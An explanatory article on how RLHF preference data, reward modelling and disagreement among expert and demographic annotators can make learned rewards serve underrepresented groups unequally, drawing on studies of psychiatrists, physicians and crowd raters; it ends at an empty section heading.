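# How expert disagreement and biased preference datasets make learned rewards unfair to underrepresented groups

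## How recorded preferences become a reward, and what makes a reward unfair

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on records of which answers people preferred. A developer shows someone a question and two answers written by a language model, then records which answer the person thinks is better. Many thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset. The developer uses this dataset to build a reward, which is a number that a computer can assign to any answer. The number is high if people would probably pick the answer and low if they would not. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

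The reward combines many people's preferences into a single number. These people disagree, sometimes along lines of age, religion, country or professional training, and they are seldom a representative sample of the model's eventual users. Researchers on fairness in machine learning ask whether the reward serves some users worse than others, and at which point in the process that happens.

### From choices to scores

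Developers usually train language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, name it as the basis of GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. It has three phases, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then give it prompts (questions or instructions a user might type) and collect pairs of responses. Annotators, who may be online contractors or trained experts, say which response in each pair they prefer, and those preferences train a second network, the reward model. In the last phase, reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators choose only among the responses they are shown, so the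 data can't record a preference for an answer that wasn't sampled, even if many people would have liked it.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison and which also suits sports teams. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ is

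$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing the loss

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one they passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

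Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and 80 choose A while 20 choose B. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, the average loss is $-0.8\log\sigma(d) - 0.2\log(1-\sigma(d))$. With no gap between the scores, the loss is 0.69. Widening the gap fits the 80 labels better and the 20 labels worse. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, which means $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. At a gap of 3, the loss is back up to 0.65. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 1.39 and 0 fit the labels as well as scores of 101.39 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best trained model.

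A gap of 1.39 doesn't show who the 20 were. All 100 people may have wavered, each with an 80% chance of picking A, or 80 may have been sure of A and 20 just as sure of B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Every response has one true value, a randomly drawn annotator adds a personal bias to each, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. The model therefore treats disagreement as random variation around a value that everyone shares, which is a poor description of a group whose members all lean the same way on some topic.

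Hardly any dataset has 100 labels for one pair, though. Sun and colleagues point out that a response is normally compared with just one other response, once. By contrast, people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a preference dataset, the 80 to 20 split is usually spread across many similar pairs with one label each. A reward model has to generalize across those pairs, and someone reading through the dataset would see no disagreement.

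### From scores to a trained model

Developers call the language model in training the policy, and the starting model they keep it close to the reference model. The last phase of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ (the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reference model was equally likely to write A or B, the trained model favours A by 4 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, the same ratio as the annotators, and by 16 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$. So both the size and the direction of a score gap matter in training.

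Learning a reward from preferences is offline if it uses only data collected beforehand. In the standard pipeline, the reward model is trained offline. The policy then generates new responses, and the reward model scores them without an annotator reviewing them. How much those scores can be trusted depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the kinds of responses the policy will produce. For fairness, coverage must also include different kinds of prompts and annotators.

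Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same stored pairs and skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the reward appears in terms of the policy itself, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses that extra term cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model:

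$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For the pair with the 80 to 20 split, this loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\ln 4$. The policy's probabilities still encode a reward, and it rests on the same assumption about annotators. Offline DPO also depends more on the dataset's coverage, according to Raheja and Pochhi, because training never samples responses outside the dataset. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now more often use iterative versions, where a reward model labels new responses from the policy. These versions therefore use a separate reward model again.

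Besides human labels, developers now use preferences from general-purpose language models, and some methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, steer a model with principles that people wrote down. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics, which are written scoring criteria, as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where nobody can simply check an answer.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

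The intraclass correlation (ICC) is one of two common statistics for inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people give the same items the same ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give the example of six measurements of how far a joint in the spine bends. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6/22.4, or 0.43. Similarly, an ICC of 0.27 for ratings of chatbot responses would mean that about 27 percent of the variation comes from differences between the responses, and the rest from who did the rating and from chance.

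Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. These cut-offs are conventions. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of hospital pharmacists in Germany, uses a more lenient scale by the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti, on which only values below 0.40 are poor. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) also takes 0.40 as the usual minimum.

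An ICC can describe the reliability of a single rater or of the average of several. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters graded the behaviour of chat models, and on one scale the ICC was 0.62 for a single rater and 0.87 for the mean of all four. Both figures come from the same ratings, and the second is higher because averaging cancels some of the error, not because the raters agreed more.

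Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random rating would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, random rating gives 0, and a value below 0 suggests that raters systematically disagree. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary thresholds: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and less than 0.67 is poor.

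Percent agreement makes raters look more consistent than alpha does because it doesn't correct for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, reported uncorrected agreement of 72 to 77 percent. Two raters choosing at random between two equally likely options would agree half the time. If both options come up equally often, 75 percent agreement corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.5.

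Both statistics can also mislead in the other direction. If the items barely differ, there is little real variation to detect, and the coefficient drops even though the raters agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, alpha was slightly negative for four models that never left the lowest stage of one scale, although the raters agreed on those models most. A more important weakness for fairness is that alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error, as Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. A low value could come from careless annotators or from two groups with firm and opposite convictions.

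### Measuring how well a reward matches each group

Once a reward model exists, an auditor can check its rankings against the choices of people whose group is known. Li and colleagues define a group agreement rate for this. They take every pair of responses that members of a group have compared and count how often the reward model puts the two in the same order as the person did. A ranking of four responses counts as six pairs. Agreement disparity is the largest difference in this rate between any two groups:

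$$\Delta = \max_{s,t}\,|A(s) - A(t)|, \qquad A(s) = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}}{\text{all pairs that group } s \text{ compared}}$$

An invented example with three age groups:

| Group | Pairs compared | Same order as the reward model | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 35 to 64 | 500 | 330 | 66% |
| 65 and over | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The disparity is 8 percentage points. Overall agreement is 68 percent, close to the figure for the youngest group, because that group supplied most of the pairs. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss the disparity.

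The disparity can also be misleading. A reward model that chose at random would agree with every group about half the time, so its disparity would be about zero. If the oldest annotators split 62 to 38 among themselves on every pair, no single score could agree with more than 62 percent of their choices. The gap would then come from disagreement within the group, and a better reward model could not close it.

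Agreement also counts a response that leads by 0.1 the same as one that leads by 3, although training takes the size of the score gap into account. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, therefore ask that a reward model get the strength of preferences right as well as their order. Their fairness condition requires that a chosen measure of performance differ by no more than a set tolerance between any two groups. One version compares the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. They also define "group" more broadly, as either the users or the people a prompt is about.

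### Three senses of unfairness

In published work, "unfair" refers to at least three different faults. One is unequal accuracy, meaning that the reward predicts one group's preferences less well than another's. Agreement disparity measures this difference.

A reward can also be unfair by scoring a group's language or views lower. To test for this, Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions as a member of various groups and compared the average rewards. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compares average rewards across eight demographic groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes a related fault, in which reward models systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Comparing averages is safest when every group's text answers the same prompts, because Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts have no common zero.

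The last is unequal influence, which is a fault in the procedure regardless of the resulting scores. A group might make up 30 percent of a model's users but supply 5 percent of the labels, or the pooling method might give its labels less weight. From here on, "underrepresented" describes a group whose share of the labels is smaller than its share of the people the model serves.

A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a reward model might take 2 points off every response written in a particular dialect. If speakers of the dialect compare only pairs in which both responses use it, the deduction doesn't change the difference between the two scores, and the model can agree with their preferences as often as it agrees with everyone else's. But when a dialect response is compared with an equally good one in standard English, the formula gives it a 12 percent chance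 of being preferred. Li and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which a reward model gives every response the same score, so it scores all groups equally but predicts nobody's preferences.

A group's influence on the reward can also differ from how accurately the reward predicts its preferences. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of users and supplies 20 percent of the labels, and on some question all its members prefer B while everyone else prefers A. The labels split 80 to 20, and the reward scores A 1.39 higher than B. Although every label counted equally, the reward matches the majority's preference on this question and contradicts that of every minority member. A second group might supply no labels but share the majority's tastes. The reward would predict this group's preferences very well, but if those preferences changed, the dataset would not reflect the change.

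A reward model can also fail a test without being unfair. A view can score low because it is false or cruel, and few people would want a reward model to correct for that. A penalty on dialect is much harder to defend when the content is the same. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven pools of annotators explain the disparities they found, which is plausible, but they examined finished reward models and did not retrain any on labels from a different mix of people. Outsiders can measure accuracy and scores on any reward model they can run, but to measure influence they would need to know who supplied the labels, which developers often don't document.

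## Why trained experts disagree about the best response

Developers often ask experts to label responses about medicine or therapy, expecting people with the same professional training to judge by the same standard. Mental health is a hard test of that expectation because a bad reply can do serious harm and no lab test can show whether a reply was good. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate the same chatbot responses, then interviewed them to find out why their ratings differed.

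The researchers wrote messages that users might send about conditions such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one message about drinking, the user complains that the hangovers "are killing me", while a veiled version mentions only an after-work routine that has become more elaborate. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each generated 90 responses, 360 in all.

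The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the rating scales and practising on spare examples. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model had written it, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors. Two factors covered the potential severity and likelihood of harm. The other six covered quality: correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability (how practical the suggested next steps were) and boundaries (how clearly the response explained a chatbot's limits and when to see a professional).

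Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 on boundaries to 0.295 on active listening, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha was negative on four factors and lowest on boundaries (−0.203).

The raters also differed in a steady direction. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in 15 percent. Their average scores on some of the factors were:

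| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| All eight factors | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

In the printed rubric, a 5 in the two harm rows means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C found the responses the least harmful of the three raters. But Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores the other way round in their discussion, and describe Rater C as the most worried about harm. Rater C clearly gave the lowest quality scores, averaging 3.27 across the six quality factors, against 3.70 for Rater B and 4.14 for Rater A.

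The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more where the stakes were higher. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a response lay, on average, from their mean. The distance was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. It was marginally highest for hallucinations, at 0.602. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

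### What the low figures mean for preference data

Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha on boundaries to mean that when one rater scored a response high, the others scored it low. Alpha would also be negative under a simpler pattern, in which two raters give every response a 4 and the third gives every response a 2. For each response, two of the three pairs of ratings would disagree, or 67 percent. Pairs drawn at random from all the ratings would disagree only 44 percent of the time, so alpha would be −0.5, even though no rater scored any response higher than another. The real scores look rather like this pattern. Rater C gave a 2 on boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s.

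In preference data, an annotator who is equally harsh about both responses in a pair will still pick the same one as a lenient colleague. The version of the ICC that Jafari and colleagues used counts a steady difference in harshness as disagreement, so their figures probably overstate how often the psychiatrists would have preferred different responses. Most responses also scored near the top of the scale on the harm factors, so there was little real variation for the ICC to measure.

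Harshness can't fully explain the disagreement, though. If Rater C gives nearly every response the same score for boundaries, that score can rarely decide which response Rater C prefers, but it can for Rater A. The study did not collect choices between pairs of responses, so the best evidence that the psychiatrists would have chosen differently from one another is what they told the interviewers.

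### Three ideas of a good response

Expert A always considered first whether a response could hurt someone. Responses that avoided active harm usually passed, even if they offered little therapeutic help, so Expert A's scores were the highest overall.

Expert B judged responses by whether the user would go on to seek help. A perfectly safe response could still fail if it was "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C looked for cultural context and stage of life, reasoning that advice suited to one community might be completely wrong for another. Expert C also wanted a chatbot to be explicit about its limits.

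The experts' outlooks differed most clearly on boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only when the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. Expert C argued that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they could consult, and that both affect the risk. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A scored 4 on boundaries.

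Averaging those two scores gives a 3. In the rubric, a 4 describes a response that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A 2 describes one that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. A 3 describes one that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still slightly too directive. A reward model trained on the average would learn that these 163 responses were middling, although one psychiatrist found them good and the other found them inadequate.

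Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. Each level combines a disclaimer with something else, so a response that refers the user to a professional but never mentions being an AI doesn't fit any level well. The experts had to decide for themselves which part counted more.

### How averaging could affect underrepresented groups

The expert most concerned with cultural context was also the strictest about quality, and averaging three experts' scores gives that expert a third of the weight. If a developer kept every response with an average of at least 3, a response with scores of 4, 4 and 2 would pass with 3.3, even if the 2 reflected a problem that only some communities would notice. Recruiting more experts who thought like A and B would make the problem even harder to see in the average, because eight 4s and one 2 average 3.8.

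That is an inference from the ratings and interviews. The study involved no patients or users and did not measure harm to any group. It also included only one expert with a cultural orientation, Expert C, whose strictness may have had other causes. For instance, Expert C gave low boundaries scores because disclaimers were missing, not because of specific cultural mistakes.

It is also unclear whether Expert C's standard would serve underrepresented groups better. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict boundaries may discourage people who depend on a chatbot because they have little access to professional care, while lenient ones may leave users unsure of the chatbot's role. The study shows that averaging discards a considered professional judgement, but it can't show who would have been better off if a developer had followed that judgement.

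### Agreement among other physicians

Doctors disagreed with one another long before chatbots existed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75 percent concordance, and only 48 percent on borderline cases. When doctors judge text from a language model, their agreement depends heavily on the question.

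In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded five language models' answers to clinical questions. Their alpha for whether an answer was correct was 0.60, well above the psychiatrists' 0.07 but below the customary threshold of 0.67. Their average Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha, was 0.61. The physicians agreed less about how difficult each question was, with an alpha of 0.21.

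Borgohain and Mariathas studied a much larger set of judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing chatbots. The set contains 60,896 yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians about whether a response met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they split on 22.5 percent of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because 77 percent of all the decisions were "yes". Two physicians who said "yes" at random at that rate would split on about 35 percent of cases, so the corresponding alpha is a little under 0.4.

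Borgohain and Mariathas then measured the sources of the variation. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8 percent of it. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent, so hardly any physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. The remaining 82 percent was specific to individual cases, and medical specialty, the wording of the criterion and the content of the text explained almost none of it.

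The 2.4 percent seems to contradict the steady gaps between the three psychiatrists. The task may explain some of the difference, since a yes-or-no decision on a specific criterion leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for empathy. The figure also reflects only general leniency. A physician who favours cautious responses and one who favours warm ones could say "yes" equally often while disagreeing about which responses deserve it. Such disagreement would be counted in the 82 percent, along with ordinary inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. The data from Jafari and colleagues have the same limitation.

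Missing information and unclear wording stood out as a cause of disagreement. Other physicians had already tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The judges split on 28.0 percent of cases when information was missing or the wording was unclear, but on 13.4 percent when the medicine itself was uncertain, nearly the same as the 13.2 percent for conversations with no uncertainty. Doctors apparently found it harder to agree when they had to guess at the patient's situation than when a chatbot had to handle an open medical question.

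Expert B described the same difficulty in the psychiatric study. Experts have to imagine who will receive a response, and as Expert B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." If the message doesn't mention a user's age, culture or support at home, each expert has to guess, and the dataset doesn't record those guesses. More detailed prompts should help, but probably not by much, because the uncertainty tags explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

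### Whether training or a narrower rubric would help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer calibration would have resolved the disagreement. Their raters had already practised together, and the interviews suggested conflicting values more than confusion about the rubric. They argue that if experts keep talking until they agree, the labels may measure conformity more than independent judgement.

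Work on VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, suggests that agreement can rise substantially. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reported that 15 licensed clinicians rated an early set of conversations inconsistently, and concluded that raters needed more structured training. The team then revised the rubric. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes how six clinicians were trained to use a form with 30 specific items and given feedback after every 30 conversations. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and alpha reached 0.77.

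These clinicians were judging some of the most dangerous material a chatbot handles, the kind on which the psychiatrists had disagreed most. They had more context than the psychiatrists, because they read whole conversations of up to 20 turns rather than a single message and reply. All six also worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have inflated their agreement. Even so, about a quarter of the ratings weren't unanimous. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale, because a single serious failing puts a response in the worst category.

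The VERA-MH rubric also settles the question that divided Experts A and C. It rates a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so clinicians who follow the rubric will agree on this whatever they privately think. A narrower rubric can therefore raise agreement by moving a value judgement from the annotators to the people who write the rubric. That may be sensible for a safety test, but the labels no longer show the disagreement that remains among clinicians.

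Narrow questions produce the most agreement when they ask for a description. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators from a university counselling programme read 60 replies to people describing their troubles on Reddit and marked whether each of nine behaviours was present and, if so, how strong it was. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for offering another way to see the situation, but only 0.40 for endorsing the user's own account of events, such as who was to blame. With so few replies, the last figure is very uncertain (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.64), but the order makes sense. Annotators can easily see comforting language, but to decide whether a reply has taken the user's side, they need a view of what a neutral reply would be.

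Chi and colleagues gave an adapted version of the same rubric to 94 American adults without clinical training. These raters' ICCs were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.08 on the same three kinds of behaviour. A majority of them noticed only 60 percent of the endorsements that both trained annotators had marked. So professional training seems to help people recognize these behaviours in a response, even if it doesn't make them agree on whether the response is good.

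The raters, material and rubric differed across these studies, and none of the studies compared the same experts using two different rubrics or after two different amounts of training. Jafari and colleagues studied only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so their study can't show how common each outlook is or how many others exist. They call it an existence proof that, in at least one careful study, experts disagreed too much for an average of their scores to be trustworthy.

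### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A dataset can also preserve disagreement deliberately. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, describe MENTAT, a set of 203 multiple-choice questions about everyday psychiatric work. Nine American clinicians wrote and annotated it without help from a language model. Each question on diagnosis, treatment or monitoring has one correct answer out of five. The other 57 questions, on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where) and documentation, are ambiguous by design. In one, a psychiatrist is at the gym at the weekend when a patient across the room smiles, waves and returns to his workout. The question is how the psychiatrist should respond.

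Eight clinicians scored the answers to these 57 questions. They rated each answer separately from 0 to 100 for how valid it was, so they could rate several highly. Lamparth and colleagues collected 657 sets of scores, about 11.5 per question, and converted them into preferences. If a clinician gave one answer 80 and another 30, that counted as preferring the first, and ties counted for nothing. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model with two extra numbers for each clinician $a$:

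$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(b_a + s_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $s_a$ is how sharply the clinician separates better answers from worse ones. The offset $b_a$ allows for other habits, such as a tendency to single out one favourite. The model can therefore attribute some differences between clinicians to how they use the scale. In the final step, the researchers dropped $s_a$ and $b_a$ and converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 for each question. One of the experts also identified plainly wrong answers, such as an incorrect billing code, and the researchers set the probabilities of those answers to zero.

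The result for a question might be 50 percent for one answer, 30 percent for another and 20 percent for a third. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from slightly below zero on some questions to 0.8 on others. Lamparth and colleagues kept the questions with the lowest values, which many projects would discard, because the disagreement could reflect the ambiguities they wanted to capture. As with an 80 to 20 split in ordinary preference labels, the probabilities don't show whether individual clinicians were unsure or the group was divided, but the researchers also published the individual scores.

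MENTAT also lets researchers change a patient's age, ethnicity or gender while keeping everything relevant to the decision the same. The clinicians' own scores didn't differ detectably with the patient's gender, although Lamparth and colleagues say they would need more annotations to be sure. But across 21 language models, average accuracy on monitoring questions was 81 percent for men, 74 percent for non-binary patients and 71 percent for women. It was 79 percent for patients described as Asian and 63 percent for those described as Hispanic.

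No group had the lowest accuracy on every task. On diagnosis, accuracy was 90 percent for the youngest patients and 76 percent for the oldest, but on monitoring it was 71 percent for the youngest and 77 percent for the oldest. Part of the effect may come from wording alone. On monitoring, the models scored 78 percent for patients described as "Black" and 70 percent for those described as "African American", two labels that largely cover the same people. The models were also from an older generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lamparth and colleagues tested finished chat models and didn't trace the differences to any stage of training, so the results can't show whether preference labels caused them.

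## How annotators from different groups judge the same response

Most preference labels come from members of the public, who lack the professional training of the clinicians described above. If they disagree along lines of age, ethnicity or politics, a developer's choice of annotators will bias the reward towards some groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting ratings from several groups and then training language models on each group's ratings.

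The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Each person rated five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating each response. The prompts all concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering, wrote all the responses. The researchers instructed it to write some of them as an empathetic person, or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

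People gave the same response different ratings in about 85 percent of cases. The figure is high because Ali and colleagues counted any difference, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96 percent of the time.

Some of the differences followed group lines. These are the statistically significant ones:

| Comparison | Dimension | Odds ratio |
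|---|---|---|
| Men against women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men against women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives against liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black against White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black against White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 against 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Ali and colleagues report odds ratios as percentages. When they say that Black participants rated responses 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants, they are referring to an odds ratio of 1.44, which is different from a 44 percent increase in the ratings themselves. If 40 percent of White participants agree that a response is emotionally aware, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.44 gives 0.96, which corresponds to 49 percent of Black participants agreeing, a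 gap of 9 percentage points. Similarly, men rated responses "18% less toxic", which would mean that 35 percent of men call a response toxic when 40 percent of women do.

The analysis made 70 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results. The four strongest, including both results for Black participants, are too strong to attribute to chance. Americans and Germans didn't differ detectably on any dimension, and Black and White participants gave almost identical toxicity ratings. Participants of Middle Eastern or North African background had the same odds ratio for emotional awareness as Black participants (1.44), but there were only 23 of them, compared with 138 Black participants, so that result could be due to chance. Real differences can also easily go undetected in a group that small.

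### Why a higher average is not a preference

Like a lenient psychiatrist, a generous group can rate everything higher and still prefer the same responses as everyone else. Here is an invented example with average ratings from three groups:

| Group | Response A | Response B | Average | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.75 | A |
| South | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.35 | A |
| East | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.75 | B |

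South rates the responses 0.6 points higher than North on average, but both groups prefer the same response. East has the same average as North but prefers the other response.

The odds ratios from Ali and colleagues measure this kind of generosity. To learn whether Black and White participants would rank two responses differently, the researchers would have needed many people from both groups to rate the same responses. Black participants supplied 690 ratings on each dimension for the 1,761 responses, so more than 1,000 had no Black rater.

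A group's average rating is also a poor guide to how any one member would rate a response, because members of the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, for toxicity ratings within each group. It was 0.44 for Black participants, 0.35 for White participants, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives and 0.38 for both men and women, all far below the customary threshold of 0.67.

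### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to fine-tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Each difference amounts to about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The effects appeared only in the dimension being rated. For example, models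 trained on women's toxicity ratings showed no detectable change in emotional awareness.

The choice of annotators changed the models modestly. Ali and colleagues call the higher emotional awareness scores improvements, but those scores came from GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time. No panel of Black or White participants, or of liberals or conservatives, rated the fine-tuned models' responses. Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses than White participants did, so a model trained on Black participants' ratings could produce responses that they find considerate but GPT-4o-mini does not rate that way.

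### Keeping every rating or taking a vote

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings and varied what they did when raters disagreed. Every method lowered toxicity compared with the original models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
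| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Averaging also reduces each response to a single label, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average still partly reflects a dissenting rating, since 2, 2 and 5 average 3 while the majority vote is 2. With three raters and five options, all three will often choose differently, and the researchers broke ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounts to picking one person's rating, which probably explains why these two methods gave such similar results. Only about 15 percent of the responses had unanimous ratings, so a shortage of data could explain much of their poor result.

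Finer ratings may matter more here than minority views. When Ali and colleagues kept every rating but collapsed the five-point scale to three points, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.225, and with a yes-or-no scale it was 0.198. These technical choices could also matter more than who did the rating. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between men's and women's ratings. But Ali and colleagues judged all these experiments by GPT-4o-mini's average toxicity score and didn't measure whether the models trained on every rating served any minority better.

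### Which people choose, and which model wins

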